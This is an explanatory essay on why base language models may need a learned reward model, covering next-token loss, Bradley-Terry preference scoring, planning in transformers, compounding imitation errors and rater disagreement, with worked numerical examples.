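# Why base language models need a learned evaluator

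## Base language models, reward models and the argument in outline

A large language model is a neural network that reads and produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model. Later stages turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. One tool for doing this is a reward model, a second network that scores any answer by predicting how much people would like it. The reward model is usually a modified copy of a language model. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI featured it prominently when it announced ChatGPT.

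A well-known argument holds that text prediction leaves certain gaps in base models, and that they need a learned evaluator of this kind, a model of human judgment, to fill them. To assess this argument, one has to know what a base model does and what a reward model adds.

### What a base model does with a prompt

A base model continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then added the governor of Florida, a note on John McCain, a dated entry about an executive order, and eventually the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that researchers made by further training a model from the same family, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

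The difference is clearer when the prompt is an instruction. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. A user types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. GPT-3 may well produce "Please explain climate change to a six-year old", followed by the same request about the big bang, and never explain the moon landing. Leike told Axios the same day that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. On a webpage, a line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. The output is therefore a reasonable prediction but useless as a reply. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico describes the same behaviour with a list of quiz questions, to which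 a base model adds more quiz questions.

Base models can already answer some questions without further training. Sebastian Raschka points out that a prompt ending in "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" resembles a common pattern in documents, so "Paris" is an ordinary continuation. Base models have more trouble when a request carries several constraints at once, such as a piece of structured data with one field, an exact label and no surrounding text, because pretraining does not specifically reward meeting them. Lambert describes later training as largely drawing out abilities that the base model already has, though he thinks this view fits light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models. The case for an evaluator is therefore that pretraining does not specifically favour outputs that meet a request's constraints, even when the model can produce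 them.

### The next-token loss

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal weights to make some number, the loss, as small as possible. For a base model the loss comes from the documents alone. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability of the token that actually came next, takes its logarithm, adds up these logarithms over the whole document and reverses the sign. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ:

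loss = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each term contains the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. The loss is therefore low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that occurred.

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11, or 2.41. Raising the middle probability to 0.4 would lower it to 1.71. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) write the same quantity without the minus sign and maximise it, calling it the log-likelihood. The likelihood of a text is the probability the model assigns to it, which in the original example is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09.

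No term in this formula represents a reader, a purpose or a standard of quality. A document counts because it is in the collection. If the collection contains both a clear explanation and a confident error, the loss falls when the model gives the tokens of either one a higher probability.

### Examples, comparisons and trial and error

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but changes the training text. People write or choose example answers to a range of prompts, and developers continue training the model on them. Xiao and Zhu explain that the loss is computed only on the answer's tokens. If the prompt is an instruction to square the number 2, for example, only the tokens of the answer "The result is 4" count. Fine-tuning uses tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer if they are good, while pretraining uses billions or trillions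 of tokens.

Human comparisons are another kind of data. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Xiao and Zhu also mention star ratings and rankings of longer lists, but they treat the paired choice as one of the simplest and most common forms. It is useful because people can make the choice without being able to state the rule behind it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what a helpful answer needs: accuracy, relevance, politeness, the right amount of detail, honesty about uncertainty and, in many contexts, safety. A hand-written scoring rule cannot easily capture all of these, and a system may exploit a poor rule at the expense of what its designers wanted. Each comparison also marks one answer as worse, which is information that example answers lack. Lambert counts this negative feedback among the differences between RLHF and fine-tuning on examples.

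Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score called the reward instead of correct answers to copy. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The temperature is the state, switching the heater on or off is the action, and each moment within two degrees of the target earns a reward of 1. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in a given state. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward.

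A language model fits this scheme without alteration. The prompt and the tokens written so far form the state, the next token is the action, and the policy is the probability distribution that the model already computes:

π(next token | state) = p(next token | prompt and tokens so far)

"Policy" and "language model" name the same network, trained in different ways. Under the next-token loss, the model learns to predict text that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and a score for each finished answer determines which kinds of answer become more likely. The usual method also penalises the policy for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model.

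All this requires a score. The rules of a game provide one, but there are no comparable rules for scoring an explanation of the moon landing written for a six-year-old.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

A reward model fills that place. To build one, developers usually start from a language model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and replace its last layer. The old layer produced a probability for every token in the vocabulary; the new one produces a single number. The network reads the prompt x and a complete answer y, arrives at an internal vector h for the last token, and multiplies that vector by a column of learned weights w:

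r(x, y) = h · w

The scoring layer adds very few weights. Llama 3.1 405B uses internal vectors of 16,384 entries, so a scoring layer for it would need about 16,000 weights, compared with about 405 billion in the rest of the network. Nearly everything a reward model can detect about an answer, such as its topic, its tone and whether it addresses the prompt, depends on what the underlying language model had already learned.

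Fitting the scores takes some ingenuity, because nobody has said what number any answer deserves. The data show only which of two answers a person preferred. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 makes the connection. It gives each item in a contest a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

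A neural network produces scores that can be negative, so one writes each strength as e raised to the power of the score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power r(A) then leaves an expression in which only the difference between the scores appears:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. It gives one half at zero, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones.

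If two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that the first answer would win 73 out of 100 comparisons. The original form of the formula gives the same result, since the strengths are 4.48 and 1.65, and 4.48 is 73% of their sum. A difference of 2 would correspond to 88%, and 3 to 95%.

During training, the loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person in the example chose the answer with the higher score, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as strong. Like the next-token loss, this is minus the log-probability of something that happened, but the event is now a human judgment rather than the appearance of a token in a document. A reward model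 is in this sense also a predictor, and its scores can be treated as a measure of quality only because they predict human judgments.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%, as does any other pair one point apart, so a score of 1.5 doesn't by itself mean that an answer is good. Developers can put the zero wherever they like. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted the scale so that the example answers people had written averaged zero. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every answer about tax law and none to any poem wouldn't change any predictions. Their choices therefore don't establish whether a given tax answer is better than a given poem.

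The formula also assumes that one scale fits all the judgments. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of a group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

Xiao and Zhu stress that the reward model learns from paired answers but, once trained, scores each answer separately, which makes it usable in reinforcement learning. It can score an answer that nobody has read, though that score may not be reliable. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the term "reward model" because it suits a target for optimisation better than it suits an accurate picture of human values.

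### From game-playing agents to language models

People first used learned rewards for agents that act in simulated worlds. Lambert's history mentions TAMER, an early system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one, and treats a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as central. In that work, people compared short clips of agents playing Atari video games, and a network learned from their choices what to reward. In 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general approach to aligning AI systems with what their users want. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick quote Leike and colleagues' claim that the approach favours no particular ethical outlook or set of preferences, provided that people supply enough feedback.

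Researchers soon applied the method to language models. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices among four continuations of a text. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues switched to paired choices and focused on summaries. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* credits their paper with popularizing the phrase "reward modeling". By 2022 OpenAI had extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT.

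Atari games have a built-in score, so researchers could check whether an agent that earned a high learned reward was also playing well. Helpfulness has no built-in score, so researchers lost this check when they applied the method to language models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick make a related point about the method's roots in control theory, where success has a clear definition. They argue that the notion of value is more complex or simply vague in language, yet the methods for optimising it stayed much the same.

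### The argument and its two conclusions

Textbooks and papers tend to give the reasons for a reward model one at a time. Put together, they make the following argument.

1. Likelihood is not helpfulness. A model can assign accurate probabilities to text and still fail to produce what the person at the keyboard needs.
2. People cannot judge every output. Reinforcement learning generates far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.
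3. Next-token training ignores long-term preferences. Its loss concerns one token at a time and takes no account of what people want from the whole answer, or from what comes after it.
4. A learned evaluator can supply each missing thing: a measure of quality, a judgment when no person is present, and a score that looks beyond the next token.
5. Therefore a base model needs a learned evaluator.

The best-supported part of the argument is that a likely continuation may not be a helpful one, as the moon-landing prompt shows. Ouyang and colleagues called the next-token objective "misaligned" for this reason. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed GPT-3's untruthful and toxic outputs partly to its training to predict the next word rather than perform the user's task safely.

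The shortage of human judges is a matter of cost. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents it this way, with an AI model providing the reward so that developers need to consult people less often. The shortage is a reason to build a reward model only if a developer wants to train on the model's own answers, because fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples produces no new outputs to grade.

The argument about long-term preferences is vaguer than it looks. Lambert draws the closest distinction, between fine-tuning, which updates the model token by token, and RLHF, which works on whole responses. But a preference about a whole response is long-term only compared with a preference about a single token. In the standard set-up Lambert describes, the policy receives one prompt, writes one answer and receives one reward, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. A reward model trained and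 used this way accounts for consequences only up to the end of the reply, so it doesn't measure whether the user comes back confused the next day. An evaluator's horizon, meaning how far ahead it accounts for consequences, depends on what the people comparing responses could see and on how developers use the score.

The argument must also move from "can supply" to "needs". Its conclusion has a weak form and a strong one, and the premises support them to very different degrees. In the weak form, training needs some source of evaluation beyond likelihood. This follows almost at once from the premise that likely answers are not always helpful, since something other than likelihood then has to favour the helpful ones. Even supervised fine-tuning easily meets this requirement, although its loss is the ordinary next-token loss, because the people who wrote or chose the examples did the evaluating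 before training began.

In the strong form of the argument, the source of evaluation must be a separately trained reward model. This doesn't follow without an extra premise that rules out the alternatives, because showing that a reward model can do the job doesn't show that nothing else can. One alternative is to train the language model directly on preference comparisons, which define the reward implicitly. This method is standard enough that *Large Language Models* (2026) lists it beside the learned reward. Another alternative, for some tasks in mathematics and programming, is to check the result exactly.

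Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release, many companies doubted that they needed RLHF at all, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. He thinks the evidence has gone against this view. Even if he is right, that shows only that training on example answers is not enough. It leaves open whether using comparisons to improve on those answers requires a separate reward model.

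## In what sense next-token likelihood is local

The next-token loss has one term for each token, and these terms add up to the negative log-likelihood of the whole sequence. People who say that next-token training ignores the longer run usually point to the separate terms, but "local" describes some parts of the procedure much better than others.

### From one token to the whole text

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a text as a product. One takes the probability of the first token, multiplies it by the probability of the second token given the first, and carries on to the end:

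p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the next-token loss comes to

− Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = − log p(x₁, …, xₙ)

The right-hand side depends only on the probability of the whole text. The two sides are exactly equal for any model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes next-token training as exact maximum likelihood, which means searching for the model that makes the collected texts most probable.

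A small example, adapted from Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), makes this easy to check. Imagine a language with two tokens, a and b, in which every text is two tokens long. In the training collection, 44% of the texts are ab, 28% are ba, 28% are bb, and none are aa. A perfect predictor gives a probability 0.44 as the first token and b probability 0.56. After a, it gives b probability 1. After b, it gives each token probability 0.5. Its two losses on the text ba are 0.58 and 0.69, which add up to 1.27, the negative natural logarithm of ba's frequency, 0.28.

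The perfect predictor's loss, averaged over the collection, is 1.074 per text. If it instead gave a and b equal probability as the first token, its average loss would be 1.081. Any other departure from the true frequencies also raises the average. Sampling from the perfect predictor one token at a time produces ab 44% of the time, and ba and bb 28% of the time each. More generally, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for every distribution over texts, some next-token predictor reproduces it.

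The objective is therefore already a loss on whole texts, so it isn't short-sighted in the simplest sense. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls next-token prediction mismatched because nearly all evaluations of language models judge the entire output and not individual tokens. The mismatch is real, but the size of the unit isn't its cause, because the next-token loss summed over an answer measures how probable the entire answer was.

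### Information about later text

The 0.56 for a first token of b is the combined probability of ba and bb. In general, the probability of a next token is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it, so an accurate prediction of one word depends on what might come after. For example, whether the next word of an answer should be "an" depends on whether "elephant" is coming.

Experiments have found information of this kind inside language models. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, had guessed that Claude wrote rhyming verse word by word without much forethought. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts experiments by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku that suggested otherwise. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model could complete the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line,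 its internal state already contained a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that component, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" and also differed in the middle.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, including every available base version. They averaged a model's internal states at the ends of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token while the model was writing. Without this change, Google's Gemma 2 9B continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the last word of each second line, hid the first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme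 more often than chance, so the middle of the line had been leading up to it.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the computation at each position can use the internal states from earlier positions. A poor prediction at the hundredth token therefore produces corrections to the computation at the tenth. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways useful information might end up at the earlier position. The network might compute something there that helps only with later tokens, which the paper calls pre-caching. Or the features that help with the present token might also help with later ones, which it calls breadcrumbs.

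To separate the two, they trained some networks with the backward corrections blocked. On an artificial task designed to require advance computation, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the blocked network's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 from always answering zero. On ordinary language, blocking the corrections did little harm to models the size of GPT-2, but the harm was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion weights.

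Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that the same restriction raised loss more in tiny models trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29. The restricted models still learned simple syntax. In Gemma 2, however, the features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less than other features to guessing the tokens ahead, which Rofin and colleagues take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. How far ahead the information reaches also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph carried information about much later ones. It is unsettled how much of this counts as planning, but next-token training clearly doesn't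 confine a network to information about the next token.

### Choosing one token at a time

The procedure is still local in three ways. The model usually selects one token before computing the next. During training, it always predicts from the true preceding text, never from its own mistakes. The loss equals a whole-text loss but is a sum of one-token terms, which matters when the model can't fit the data exactly.

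In the two-token language, committing early leads to a less likely text even when the predictor is perfect. A program that always takes the most likely token starts with b, which has probability 0.56, rather than a, which has 0.44. Either continuation then gives a text of probability 0.28, while the most likely text, ab, has probability 0.44.

A milder version of the same problem arises when developers make a model favour its likelier outputs without always taking the top one. One way is to square the probabilities and rescale them so that they add up to 1. If developers square the probabilities of whole texts, a as the first token has a weight of 0.44², or 0.194, and b has a weight of 0.28² + 0.28², or 0.157, so a is more likely. Developers commonly square the probabilities token by token instead, which is a form of low-temperature sampling. Then a still has a weight of 0.194, but b has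 a weight of 0.56², or 0.314, so b is more likely.

Squaring token by token adds up the probabilities of all of a token's continuations and then squares the total, whereas squaring whole texts squares each probability before adding. Under token-by-token squaring, a token with many moderately likely continuations can therefore end up with a higher probability than a token with one very likely continuation. After rescaling, squaring whole texts raises the probability of ab from 0.44 to 0.55, while squaring token by token lowers it to 0.38, the opposite of the intended effect if the aim is to favour likely texts. Karan and Du base a method of sampling from a sharpened base model on this difference.

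The short-sightedness comes from the rule for choosing tokens, not from next-token training. The same predictor underlies all of these results, and sampling from it without sharpening reproduces the collection exactly. A developer can change the rule without retraining the model.

### Training on the true preceding text

In training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, a setup called teacher forcing. Even if it would have chosen a different third token, it is given the true one when it predicts the fourth. In use there is no true text, so the model continues from whatever it has written.

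Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that critics of next-token prediction have confused problems in generation with problems in training, and they designed a puzzle to expose the training problems. In the puzzle, several arms run outward from a central node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists the connections and names the start, which is the central node, and the goal. The answer is the sequence of nodes between them. The easy way to find it is to trace the arm back from the goal to the centre. But teacher forcing shows the model the correct earlier nodes during training, which allows a shortcut. Once the model sees the first node on the correct arm, it can find each later node by looking up the previous one in the list. This shortcut fits every token of the answer except the first step out from the centre, which is the only step that requires looking ahead. Because the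 shortcut accounts for the rest of the answer, training gives the model too little signal to learn that first step.

Transformers failed at the puzzle, and so did Mamba, which has a different architecture. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for pretrained models given 200,000 training examples. Their accuracy was 50% with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with twenty, the same as picking an arm at random.

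This is consistent with the chain rule, because a predictor that solves the puzzle exists and would have a lower loss. Training didn't find that predictor, so an argument about the best possible predictor may not hold for the one a developer trains.

### When mistakes compound

The more familiar worry about teacher forcing is that errors build up. Suppose the texts in the two-token language had a third token. No training text begins with aa, so a model that wrote aa by mistake would have had no examples of what should follow it, and might well make another mistake.

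Bachmann and Nagarajan give the simplest calculation. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 86.6%. The calculation assumes a single correct answer, so it overstates the problem for most writing. An explanation of the moon landing, for example, can continue without trouble after an unexpected word.

A stronger result comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. Next-token prediction is a special case, with the writers of the training text as the experts. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts on its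 own.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a calculation to explain why errors can grow with the square of the run's length. With an error rate of ε per step, the first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner never recovers, it gets all T − t + 1 steps from that point on wrong. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives an average of about 4.9 bad steps in a run of 100 and about 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

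So the quadratic growth depends on the learner being unable to recover from a mistake. It also depends on ε being measured only in situations the expert reaches, which puts no limit on errors elsewhere. DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method, addresses this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. If the expert can also recover quickly from a bad move, the damage grows only in proportion to length. Applying DAgger to a language model would mean having people continue the model's own flawed drafts.

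*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that quadratic growth isn't inevitable even without such corrections, provided the imitator is trained with the logarithmic loss, as language models are. The result assumes that the family of models under training contains the expert's true behaviour, that the family's complexity stays under control as the texts get longer, and that the quality of a whole run falls on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1. Under those conditions, the number of examples needed to reach a given quality doesn't grow with length.

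The complexity condition reconciles this with the older result. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, and Foster and colleagues recover that growth when a model has separate parameters for each step and every step carries its own cost. Transformers use the same weights at every position, so they don't meet the first of these conditions. Quadratic growth can also return in the worst case if costs accumulate at each step and the expert's choices are partly random. This exception is harder to dismiss because a writer's choices are partly random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance held steady or improved slightly as runs got longer. Results for language generation were broadly similar but less clear-cut.

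### When the model cannot fit the data

Assuming that the model family contains the true source is a strong assumption, because no network can represent the distribution of all human text exactly. In the two-token language, a limited model might have to choose its second token without looking at the first. It would then minimize the next-token loss by matching the frequencies at each position, putting a in the first position 44% of the time and in the second 28% of the time. Although these frequencies are correct, the model's distribution over whole texts is badly wrong. It writes aa 12% of the time, though aa never occurs in the collection, and its most common text is bb, at 40%.

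Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token training may select a model whose error is around H times as large as that of the best model in the family, up to the maximum possible error, where H is the length of the texts in tokens. They measure error by squared Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions, here over whole texts. Leaving constants aside, an achievable error of 0.001 could become 0.5 for texts of 500 tokens.

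Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that fits the model through a sum of one-token losses can suffer this growth in the worst case, whichever loss it uses. The data contain enough information to avoid it, and a method that compares models by the probabilities they give to whole texts stays within a constant factor of the best model. But that method searches over pairs of competing models, which is impractical at any real scale. For a simplified class of language models, they prove that no efficient algorithm can eliminate the growth with length, given a standard assumption from cryptography. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, extra computation can divide the factor of H by any fixed number.

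This is the best argument for calling the loss itself local, but it has limits. The proof that covers every one-token loss uses models with separate parameters at each position and a best achievable error of 2⁻ᴴ, which is practically zero for all but very short texts. It establishes that one-token losses can cause significant extra error in principle, but not how much they cause in a large transformer trained on ordinary documents.

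### Training models to look ahead

If training is too local, one remedy is to make it depend more on later tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success on their path puzzle by training models to predict several tokens at once, without giving them the correct preceding tokens of the answer. Thankaraj and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and changed the data instead. Their method, Trelawney, copies text from later in a document and inserts it earlier, between special markers. In the path puzzle, the model receives some nodes from further along the correct arm before it predicts the first step.

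On graphs with short arms, accuracy rose to 100% with two, five and twenty arms, even when the model wrote its answer normally, with no inserted hint. Longer arms were harder: with two arms of ten nodes, normal generation stayed at about 50%, but a model that first wrote its own intermediate goal reached 91%. The method also raised accuracy from 27% to 48% on the largest problems when the model traced an algorithm that finds connected groups in a graph.

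Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, changed the computation instead. At selected points, their model feeds its internal states back into itself for several steps before it writes a token, and these steps are trained to predict the tokens that actually come next. To test whether any extra computation would work as well, they also trained a model with the same number of blank "pause" tokens.

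| Task | Ordinary next-token training | Pause tokens | Lookahead training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (reasoning questions) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Extra computation accounts for about half the gain on the small Sudoku and none of it on the large one, so looking ahead clearly helped. The gain on mazes was slight.

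In these puzzles, a wrong early move ruins everything after it. They show that a model can fail to learn from ordinary training how the right early move depends on what comes later, and that a modest change to the training will teach it. The puzzles also have known correct answers. In a Sudoku collection, the text that comes next is the solution, so predicting the text better means solving the puzzles better. Both methods still train the model to match existing text.

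### Looking ahead without a preference

The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pretraining "consequence-blind" because the training text is already fixed. The model's predictions cannot affect what comes next, so steering toward easier text would not lower its loss. In the two-token language, a text that starts with *a* is easy to finish, because *b* always follows. A model could make its later predictions trivial by nearly always starting with *a*. But if it gave that start a probability of 0.9, its average loss would rise from 1.074 to 1.72, because 56% of the real texts start with *b*. The post adds that this reasoning weakens when the training data include text that language models wrote, as they increasingly do.

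A model trained on next-token likelihood has no incentive to steer towards either easy text or good text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for any measure of text quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the model's texts is lower than that of the source's texts by at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. Because this holds for measures of unhelpfulness as well as helpfulness, a well-trained model is neither much more nor much less helpful than the text it learned from.

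The valid part of the complaint about the longer run is thus narrower than the word "local" suggests. Likelihood training takes account of what text will follow, sometimes a long way ahead, but not of whether that text will be good. Suppose that ba is a correct explanation and ab a common misconception. The model with the lowest possible loss still writes ab 44% of the time and ba 28% of the time, and a predictor that could look ahead to the end of every text would do the same.

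## Probable text and text that people judge good

A next-token predictor that fits its training text well is about as helpful as that text. Making it more helpful requires a standard other than likelihood. Several standards are possible, because the answer a reader likes at first may not be one they still like after closer reading, or one that benefits them.

### Four things an answer can be

Suppose a new parent asks whether a baby should sleep on its front or its back, and a language model replies, "On its front, because a baby on its back may choke if it vomits." This advice is wrong, because sleeping on the front raises the risk of sudden infant death. Baby-care books and many doctors gave the same advice for decades, but since the early 1990s health authorities have told parents to lay babies on their backs.

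How probable the reply is depends on the training text. A model trained on a library from 1970 would give it a high probability, and one trained on today's web would give it a lower one, although a prompt in the style of an old childcare manual might still lead the second model to produce it.

Whether a rater prefers the reply is a separate matter. A rater with a minute to spare and no medical training may well choose it over a longer answer with more caveats, because it is clear and gives a reason. The same rater might look up current guidance and, on reflection, no longer endorse that choice.

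Whether the reply is beneficial depends on what happens to the baby, and even a careful rater can misjudge that. A conscientious rater in 1970 could have checked the advice with a doctor and endorsed it, and the advice would have been just as dangerous.

A reward model learns what raters preferred when they read the answers. Developers can bring those choices closer to what raters would endorse by giving them more time, instructions and reference material. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. When the researchers compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the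 pair. Discussion may have raised agreement by correcting careless readings or by letting the more persuasive researcher prevail.

People can also reflect on their preferences, so they may not have one fixed set for a model to learn. Lambert and colleagues point out that preferences drift over time. They also cite a minority view in economics that people have preferences about their own preferences, which makes the underlying ones very hard to measure. For instance, a rater may enjoy a flattering answer but wish they didn't. The comparison data record only which answer the rater chose, so they contain no information about benefit beyond what the rater could judge from the page. A reward model may therefore give the front-sleeping answer a high score for the same reason that the rater picked it.

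### When raters disagree

Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a hard comparison. In a post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, which the researchers consider inaccurate because she never quite says so. The other says that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses the gist of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

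The reward model's loss on these seven judgments is lowest when it gives the first summary a 4/7 chance of winning, which means a score 0.29 higher. The same small gap would result if all seven raters were nearly indifferent, or if four were certain the first summary was better and three were certain the second was. The gap also doesn't reflect how much the choice matters to each person. If 60% of raters slightly prefer an answer that would seriously harm the other 40%, that answer still gets the higher score. A policy trained to maximise the score will favour the majority's choice even when the majority is narrow.

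People often disagree about which text is best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), raters picked the best of four texts. Pairs of raters agreed 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Stiennon and colleagues' raters chose between only two summaries and agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

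Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Suppose every comparison split the raters in the same proportion. An agreement rate of 72% would imply a split of about 83 to 17, because 0.83² + 0.17² is roughly 0.72. A reward model that always identified the majority's choice would match an individual rater 83% of the time. If the raters were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, the same model would score only 72%. Developers can reduce the noise by asking several people about each pair. Taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for one judgment per pair to cover more pairs.

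Some disagreement is between groups rather than individuals. Ziegler and colleagues found that their raters and researchers had different ideas of quality, and the trained model wrote summaries that the raters liked and the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room and dismissing the weakest performers. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. So the raters had learned the researchers' standard, but that doesn't make the standard right. Stiennon and colleagues themselves advise against treating researchers' labels as the gold standard on tasks where people dispute what good behaviour is.

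### Why likelihood is a poor measure of quality

A predictor reproduces poor text as often as it occurs in its training data, and even text that developers choose as an example of good writing can be poor. News websites often print a few highlights beside an article, and researchers have long used these as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of the same articles 6.23. Most of the difference came from length, and adjusting for it reduced the score for the opening sentences to 5.68. The researchers also examined 20 cases in which raters had strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because their writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10 the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitated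 the highlights perfectly would reproduce these faults, and would do no better than a program that copies the first three sentences of each article.

Likelihood also doesn't account for the consequences of an error. Suppose a model is writing the sentence "Your baby should sleep on its back". It gives "baby" a probability of 0.8 and "infant" 0.1, and later gives "back" 0.6 and "front" 0.4. If the other words are certain, the dangerous sentence "Your baby should sleep on its front" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The correct sentence "Your infant should sleep on its back" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. The model would write the dangerous sentence more than five times as often as this correct one.

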